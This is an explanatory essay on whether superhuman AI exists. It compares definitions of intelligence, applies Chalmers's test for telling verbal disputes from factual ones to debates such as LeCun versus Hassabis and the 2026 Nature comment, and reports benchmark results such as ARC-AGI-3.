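# Does superhuman AI exist? Definitions of intelligence and tests of capability

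## What is claimed when someone says that superhuman AI exists

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people. Checking whether a given machine qualifies requires specifying which people it is compared with and at what. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess compared with grandmasters. But most people who argue about superhuman AI mean a machine that outperforms humans at thinking in general. They disagree, often while considering the same machine, about whether such a machine exists, whether it ever will, and sometimes whether the idea makes sense at all.

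One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra's ability to operate a user's computer mattered especially because it gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though people dispute the exact meaning. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI long before the large companies took it up, has been using Astra too. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it does only things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

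Brockman and Goertzel agree that Astra does computer work that a capable person could do, and does it more quickly. Brockman counts the speed as part of the achievement, while Goertzel treats it as a convenience that lets him get more done. Much of their disagreement disappears once the comparison specifies how much time is allowed. If both had the same work and a single afternoon, Astra would finish first by Goertzel's own account, but he could match it if he had as long as he liked. Goertzel's point about the creative spark is harder to interpret. He might mean that Astra cannot produce certain things, which somebody could test, or that whatever it produces does not deserve the word "creative".

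### Possible, coming, or already here

"Superhuman AI is real" can mean that superhuman AI is possible, that it will exist, or that it already exists. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and pioneer of computer science, made the first two claims in 1951. He said that a machine that could think "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). Elsewhere that year, he said it was probable that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The second claim is a forecast, so it needs much more support than the claim that superhuman AI is possible.

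The claim that superhuman AI is possible is the weakest of the three and the hardest to deny. The usual argument for it is that nobody has shown that humans are at the upper limit of what minds can do, and Goertzel accordingly calls the human level "an arbitrary point". An opponent could name something people do that no machine could ever do better, or could argue that the claim is empty because "more intelligent than a human" has no definite meaning.

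Forecasts depend on how fast AI improves and whether the improvement continues. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. On the same day, Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might appear within a year if trends continue, but added, "We also might not." Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical of AI that improves itself. Someone can share Naam's doubts about the loop and still think superhuman AI is possible.

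The claim that it is already here is disputed at least as much as the forecasts, though it should be the easiest to check, since the machines are available for inspection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that existing systems had general intelligence. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" when Astra came out. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

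Walsh's example of the eight-year-old shows why it is useful to keep the claims separate. If the child wins, that counts against the view that Astra has matched the whole of human ability. It has little bearing on what a later model will do, and none on what is possible. Likewise, even an excellent argument that superhuman AI must be possible is no reason to think that anybody has built it.

### One task, many tasks, nearly all tasks

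The claims also differ in how much they cover. A rather modest one is that superhuman narrow AI exists, meaning AI that outperforms humans at one task or a small range of tasks. This has long been true. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later surpassed human players at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives both as examples of "domain-specific" superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that vastly outperforms people in one field and is of no use outside it.

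How well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do are separate matters. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which could barely put a sentence together but were general. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google turned this distinction into a grid. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, explains that the grid sorts systems into narrow and general, then ranks each by performance, from no AI through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. "Competent" means as good as half of skilled adults. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of protein molecules, is in the narrow column at the superhuman level.

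Even writers who understand what a system does can disagree about what to call it. Erler and Müller count Deep Blue as a narrow superintelligence, whereas Morris rates it as virtuoso, one level below superhuman. Musser calls a calculator superhuman, but Morris classifies it as "no AI" because it only follows rules that a programmer wrote.

The strongest claim is that superintelligence exists, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive domains. AGI, on the definition above, requires only rough parity, but the two terms are often confused. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something else such as machine consciousness. OpenAI has added to the confusion. Its charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has also used the phrase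 "generally smarter than humans". Both phrases require a machine to do better than people, while AGI in the ordinary sense only has to match them. If Brockman had his company's charter in mind when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he was announcing superhuman AI over a very wide range of work.

The evidence that chess engines are superhuman at chess is overwhelming, while hardly anyone claims that superintelligence in the full sense has arrived. The dispute over Astra concerns the wide range of systems between these two, which beat most people at a great many tasks and lose to them at others.

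### Three early definitions

The best-known early accounts of what a thinking or superhuman machine would be all describe what the machine achieves and leave aside how it works.

Turing (1950) opened *Computing machinery and intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He argued that if common usage settled what the words mean, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a substitute question based on a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Answering that is a matter of counting mistakes, which two people with opposite theories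 of thought can do together. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Turing's paper uses the word "intelligence" only once after its title.

The imitation game gives a machine no credit for superhuman abilities, since showing them would reveal that it is not a person. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, set a standard without this limit. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine would fail this standard if some clever person could still match it at a single intellectual activity, but it would only have to surpass individuals, not a laboratory or a civilisation. Good also reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent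 machine could design better machines than people can. This step begins to turn the definition into a forecast, and the runaway loop described in the newspapers of 2026 derives from it.

Most later writers use the definition from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which counts an intellect as a superintelligence if it far outstrips the "cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is less strict than Good's "all", so a machine could qualify even if it were very bad at something. In the passage that Erler and Müller reproduce, Bostrom adds that he takes no position on how the machine works or whether it is conscious. He grants that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions, but his subject is the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

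Turing, Good and Bostrom had all gone a long way towards judging machines by their performance before the present argument began. But Good's and Bostrom's definitions still contain the words "intellectual" and "cognitive", so someone has to decide which activities those words cover, such as whether comforting a frightened child or winning an election is a cognitive task. Turing avoided this difficulty by naming one game, but his test measures only performance in that game.

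### Is the trouble in the word?

One explanation for the lasting dispute is that "intelligence" has no agreed meaning, so people who affirm that superhuman AI exists and people who deny it are using the word differently. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase "smarter than humans" refers to, what the AI is smarter at, under what conditions, and with which tools. She does not accept that Astra is AGI, because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it applies equally to anyone who is certain that Astra is *not* AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

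Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, raises a more basic objection. He thinks nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as the new tests measured it, "is what the tests test", and notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions from experts, but his objection doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. If he is right, "more intelligent than any human" makes no more sense than "more Tuesday than Wednesday", though one could still claim that a system "solves more of these problems in an hour than any human".

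The rival position starts from the claim that what a machine can do is a fact, whatever anybody calls it. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, include a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Fried describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After slowing Astra's release to add safety tests, OpenAI judged that the system had reached this threshold and limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. The company could leave that question open, but it had to judge Astra's capability, meaning what the system can be shown to do under stated conditions.

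The two positions are less opposed than they look. Johnson's questions expose problems with the word "smarter", but they also list what a claim about capability has to specify, and once they are answered the claim can be tested. The remaining disagreement is over whether the answers leave out anything important, and some philosophers think they do. Tim Maudlin, in the discussion on Daily Nous, argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right typed reply to everything, and that no one would call the table intelligent. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" itself, arguing that it erases what is most important about being human. Both objections concern what people conclude from test results, not the results themselves, so they matter to a reader who wants to know whether an AI has a mind but not to one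 who only wants to know whether it could break into a bank.

As of December 2026, the leading public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Progress is uneven, however. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the newest Astra as more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

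Someone who has to judge whether superhuman AI exists can take the question in this order:

1. Find out whether the parties disagree about a word or about a machine.
2. If the word matters, see which definitions of intelligence would change the answer.
3. Decide how to rank a machine that is far above people at some tasks and below them at others.
4. Ask whether an AI could defeat or disempower humanity if it tried, a question that does not mention intelligence.
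5. Ask whether it can find out or reach what humans have not been able to.
6. Settle what such tests leave open, above all which humans the machine is up against, how many of them, and with how much time and what tools.
7. Check whether a law or a contract has already fixed a meaning, and who has the power to apply it.

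## How to tell whether a disagreement is about a word or about a machine

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word in different senses. The philosopher William James described one in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them, and a group of people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two senses.

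Arguments about superhuman AI are harder to sort out because two people may disagree both about what the term means and about what the machine can do.

### The elimination test

The obvious way to detect a verbal dispute is to ask for definitions. This often fails, since people use many words perfectly well without being able to define them. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), set out a method that doesn't depend on definitions:

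1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Ask each side to restate its claim, or some part of it, without the word.
3. See whether the restated claims still conflict.

People who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife, so their dispute is at least partly about what happened. If people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it is much harder for them to find anything else to disagree about.

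Any remaining disagreement also has to be connected to the original one. As a rough check, Chalmers suggests asking whether settling the remaining disagreement, either way, would lead the parties to agree about the original claim. If it wouldn't, they have found a related but different dispute.

People who work on AI often call the method "taboo", after *Taboo Your Words* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In the post, Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Once the word "sound" is forbidden, Albert has to say that the tree generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry that it generates no auditory experiences, and both are right. *Rationalist Taboo*, a reference page for the same community, extends the ban to every synonym. In arguments about AI, the ban has to cover many words, because someone who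 gives up "intelligent" will switch to "smart", "cognitive", "thinks" or "understands", which bring back the same ambiguity.

The test can have three results. The parties may no longer disagree, in which case the dispute was verbal. They may still disagree about a fact, such as what a machine can do or how it does it. Or they may agree about the facts and know that they use the word differently, but each may think the other should change how they use it.

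### Arguing over what a word ought to mean

Chalmers puts the dispute over Pluto in this last group. The astronomers knew they were choosing a meaning for "planet", and they disagreed about which choice would serve science and the public better. He calls such questions "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how to make a choice like this well. He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be close enough to the old one to be used in its place, exact, simple and, above all, fruitful, meaning that it lets people state more general truths. In his example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but zoologists found that they could say far more about cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and keep their gills throughout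 life, so they used the word for those. They hadn't discovered that ordinary speakers were wrong about whales. Morris's grid of AI performance is also an explication, and it should be judged by whether it helps anyone predict or decide anything.

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie was less hopeful that such choices could be settled. In 1956 he argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". Applying such a concept credits somebody with an achievement that has several parts. Reasonable people weigh the parts differently, so they keep arguing about the proper use of the word, with good arguments on each side. "Intelligence" fits this description rather well, because it is a term of praise that covers reasoning, learning, practical sense and invention. Goertzel gives great weight to the creative spark he finds missing in Astra, while Brockman is impressed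 by how quickly it gets through forms. If Gallie is right, even an exact definition of "intelligence" would leave people who weigh these abilities differently with grounds to object.

Arguments about how to use a word matter because people act on words. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism". Whether a community applies one of these words to an act can change how it treats the act, even when nobody disputes what was done. Calling a machine "intelligent" may likewise change how far people trust it. But an argument for using a word in a certain way has to rest on the consequences of using it that way, and it isn't evidence of what the machine can do.

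### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis appeared to contradict each other about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that the concept is "complete BS". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

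LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He said we feel general only because we can't imagine problems beyond us. For example, he said humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, which follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about the limits of all-purpose learning methods. But he held that a brain is general in the sense that matters, because in theory its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

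Without the words "general", "universal" and "intelligence", Hassabis would have to say that a brain with unlimited time, memory and data could learn anything that a computer could compute. LeCun would have to say that real brains, with the time and memory they have, are good at a small selection of all possible tasks and bad at the rest. Both claims can be true. LeCun's side doubts the claim about unlimited brains, but its case doesn't depend on that doubt. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even if that claim were true, people would still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis accepts that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, falls short of perfect chess because he has a finite memory and limited time to decide.

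Much of the disagreement over chess is of the same kind. LeCun compares human players with machines. Hassabis compares them with what one might expect of a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering, and he finds it amazing that such a brain invented chess, not to mention science and the 747. They judge human ability differently because they use different comparisons, but they don't disagree about how well humans play.

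Even with the word banned, LeCun and Hassabis still disagree about how far a finite brain can go beyond the tasks that evolution fitted it for. LeCun thinks not very far, while Hassabis cites modern civilisation as evidence that it can go a long way. This is a factual question, though a hard one, and researchers could study it by measuring how quickly people learn tasks unlike anything in their evolutionary past. The same question applies to machines, since a computer also has finite memory, and nobody yet knows how much a single system can learn before specialised ones outdo it.

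They also disagree about the route. LeCun said that language models, which "tokenize" the world by cutting it into word-like units, will never reach the human level. A month later, at Davos, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, but he didn't expect it from models built exactly like today's and thought that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", according to Fortune (2026). Both think something is missing but disagree about how much, which engineers will find out by building the systems.

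Chalmers's check shows that the dispute over the route to human-level AI is separate from the dispute over the word, although both came up in the same conversation. If a language model reached the human level next year, LeCun would have been wrong about language models, but he would still deny that general intelligence exists, because he denies that even humans have it. The dispute over the route is real, and it matters more than the dispute over the word.

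LeCun thinks superhuman AI is possible, though someone who read only the headline might assume otherwise. The forum thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* discusses his statement that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and one commenter points out that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports a talk in which he said of the term AGI, "I hate that term", then argued that human-level machines are possible and desirable. He and his colleagues at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, as he explained in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

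His objection to the word is best read as a proposal in Carnap's sense. He thinks that a field which takes human ability as its model of generality will aim at the wrong thing. Goldfeder and colleagues defend arguing over terms for the same reason, writing that "when defining the end goal of an entire field, semantics are extremely important". Someone can accept or reject this case for dropping "AGI" without changing their mind about any existing machine.

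People also change their use of the word over time. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He doesn't call them AGI now, because they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. He could therefore disagree with his 2019 self about whether a model is AGI even if they agreed about everything it does.

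### The *Nature* comment and its critics

The argument over whether human-level AI already exists is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that it does. They assumed that humans have general intelligence and set aside LeCun's view that nobody does, calling it "coherent and philosophically interesting" in a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous.

Their argument starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They then drop requirements that no individual person meets, which Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists as perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind and superhuman ability. They don't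 require a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody doubted his intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next tier is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had met the first two tiers, and that this is more than we require of other people before calling them intelligent. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and fairness requires that we judge machines the same way.

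In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) began by pointing out that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks, on one common usage, are tasks that require intelligence. He also thought it too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner "prove" that a lump of pyrite was gold. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics and language as a result of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself.

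Feser's main argument is an analogy with stage magic. We know that a conjuror's performance isn't real magic, however astonishing it is, because we know the kind of method he uses. Feser thinks we also know the kind of method computers use. He says they process symbols according to the symbols' physical properties, without regard to their meaning, so he concludes that a better program gives only a better imitation of intelligence.

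*Nature* also printed letters in reply. In *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argued that the comparison between people and machines is uneven because only the human mind is a black box. We attribute intelligence to people without having any other explanation of how they behave. For language models, Vannacci wrote, we have one, because engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and that mechanism accounts for what they do. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also wrote a letter. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen and colleagues of confusing high scores with general intelligence.

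#### Applying the test

Some of this disagreement disappears when we stop using the disputed words. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that AGI used to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, including the pursuit of goals, and that people who have recently embraced the term have weakened it. Chen and colleagues agree that current language models don't form goals of their own, and deny only that intelligence requires it. So the two sides agree about that feature of the machines and disagree about whether the label requires it. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a similar inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' comment. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention moving a body, which humans can do, they call this an "anthropocentric bias". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects less to the argument than to the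 question, and criticizes the comment for shifting from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

Other parts are plainly factual. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models which do well on tests do worse when conditions change only modestly, that they struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that they rely on people to set up and correct their work. Anyone can check these claims without using the word "intelligence", but they describe the models of early 2026 and may be out of date. The letter's longer version also played down the proofs that models of that period had found for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, describing them as fast recombination of known techniques.

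The largest part of the dispute is about what behaviour proves about the process that produced it, so agreeing on a meaning for "intelligence" would not settle it. Suppose Chen and colleagues said only that language models hold conversations, solve olympiad problems and reason competently across many fields. Feser could accept all of this and still say that the machine does not understand what its sentences mean. Vannacci could accept it and say that next-token prediction explains it all.

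Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but where evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can hide different processes, and they are surely right. But the difference showed up in the models' behaviour, so a fuller behavioural test would have caught it, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues.

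Vannacci's letter has a weakness that doesn't depend on any experiment. We can know that engineers trained a model to predict the next token without knowing what the model learned to do in order to predict it well. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise hold that the phrase "just next-token predictors" needs more justification than it usually gets. If a complete account of the mechanism were enough to rule out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in people. Vannacci could reply that people can't fail to be intelligent because we take the concept of intelligence from them, but that reply comes close to settling the matter by definition.

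The critics disagree about what kind of question this is. Tim Maudlin treats it as a matter of weighing evidence. He says on Daily Nous that a shopper can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery was grown, but should stop trusting the glance on learning that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a machine to produce human-sounding text should make us less ready to infer intelligence from its text. On this view, new facts could count in the machine's favour. Feser rejects this approach because he thinks a conceptual point about the method settles the question, so there is no best explanation to look for. A reader commenting on his post asked whether there is anything computers will never do because it requires intelligence. Feser names no such task in his essay. He allows that programs get "tripped up" by nuances of meaning, but adds that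 fixing the fault would only improve the simulation.

Better machines could therefore not resolve his disagreement with Chen and colleagues, and the disagreement gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular job. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI, or what language models can do without thought* traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. It supposes that Chen and colleagues would probably grant that no human-like thought goes on inside a language model. If so, the remaining disagreement is only about whether a language model could have some non-human kind of thought.

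### Where the test runs out

Chalmers recognises that barring words has a limit, and we can see it in the argument about meaning. If we bar "intelligence", Feser will speak of understanding. If we bar "understanding" too, he will speak of grasping a meaning, and after one or two more rounds he will have no words left to make his point. That doesn't show he had no point. Chalmers gives the example of two people who agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. Without "conscious", "experience" and related words, neither can state the disagreement, although Chalmers considers it real. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he calls a concept "bedrock" if it is so basic that nothing simpler can replace it. Moral words such as "ought" are another of his examples.

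People disagree about which words are bedrock. Chalmers thinks "consciousness" is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. People divide in much the same way over whether machines understand. Chalmers warns that claims to have reached bedrock are rarely plausible. "Intelligence", as most people use it in arguments about AI, doesn't seem to qualify, because much of what they want to say can be restated in terms of tasks, speed and reliability. When someone rejects every restatement, it is worth asking whether they are really talking about consciousness or understanding.

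The opposite mistake is to dismiss an argument as "just semantics" because nobody has restated it yet. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a philosophical paper, notes that this charge carries a heavy burden of proof, at least against careful speakers, because it accuses people of a pointless quarrel. The charge also has to be made against particular people, because the same sentence can be disputed for different reasons. Two engineers may disagree about whether "AGI has arrived" because they have different test results, while two philosophers with the same results may disagree because they define AGI differently.

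An agreement can also be only about a word. Huang and Agüera y Arcas have both said that AGI has arrived, but that alone doesn't show that they believe the same thing about any machine. The test works just as well on people who agree, though they seldom have a reason to try it.

Finally, people may not know what they mean. Someone who calls a chatbot intelligent may be leaving the meaning of the word to experts, as most of us do with "protein". If asked to restate the claim, they may make up a definition on the spot and then defend it out of pride. It usually helps to ask about cases instead. Would a machine count as intelligent if it could prove theorems but couldn't learn a card game? Would it count if it imitated a person perfectly by looking up stored replies in an enormous table? The answers show which features the speaker cares about, and sometimes that the speaker hasn't decided.

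## Which definitions of intelligence change the answer

A machine that could prove theorems but couldn't learn a card game would be intelligent under some of the definitions AI researchers use but not others. OpenAI encountered a milder version of this case in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The low scores "puzzled" the company, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol would have ranked above nearly everybody under a definition based on expert achievement, but below ordinary members of the public under one based on how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game.

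### Learning or doing, and at which tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. A clever person who has never studied Portuguese would fail a test of speaking it but might pass a test of learning it. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do.

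The paper plots well-known definitions on these two axes and finds three clusters. "Adaptive generalists" stress efficient learning in open-ended environments, "cognitive mirrors" stress matching the breadth of human thought, and "economic engines" stress useful work. Its own proposal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is on the learning side and covers anything important, including things people can't do.

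They prefer learning because it can be measured by how fast a system adapts to a new task, whereas testing what a system can do requires an ever longer list of benchmarks. This advantage is limited, since somebody still has to choose the new tasks. Their reasons for rejecting the other definitions are also rather loose. Their table of failures lists OpenAI's definition twice, once under the name of Morris's team, and they fault it as inconsistent in one row and impossible to assess in the other. The two questions are still worth asking of any definition, because most definitions leave at least one unanswered.

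### Achieving goals across environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. They turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

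π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the score depends mostly on simple environments.

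Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031. Agent A does well in the simple environment and badly in the complex one, while agent B is mediocre in the simple environment and perfect in the complex one.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with K = 2 and 5 | Score with K = 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
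| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

A wins in the first case. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. A machine with a built-in command for the second environment could describe it in very few bits and might need more for the first. If the complexities swap, B wins by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed. Switching reference machines can change any K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large, and it most affects the short programs, which receive most of the weight.

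Nobody can compute the exact score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure computes K. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Hutter, uses the formula only as a guide to what "more general" means. The report describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI. This is an expert opinion about breadth and is not based on a measurement.

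They add that a fair comparison would score a learning system over its whole lifetime, not a finished model once. They also consider limiting the sum to tasks that interest people now or will in the future. This would make the sum more relevant to people, but the theory would lose many of its mathematical guarantees if the limit were applied strictly.

Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss the definition as unfeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. This objection seems misplaced, because one agent can score higher than another without either scoring well. The formula gives "more intelligent than any human" a definite meaning, which addresses Brock's complaint that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity. However, the formula requires choosing a reference machine, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

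### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that developers with enough practice data can raise a system's score at almost any known task without making it better at unknown ones. In 2019 he therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills, after allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. On this view, someone who masters a game in ten minutes may be more intelligent than a program that plays it better after ten million practice rounds. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, consider Chollet's point about practice data particularly relevant to commercial models.

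His ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the human standard at the median number of actions among those who completed a level, because the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed.

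When the third version came out, every leading model scored below 1%, as R&D World reported. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for the best models of November 2026:

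| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |

Smaller systems have improved too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes agents built on an open model that ran offline on limited hardware. They scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3.

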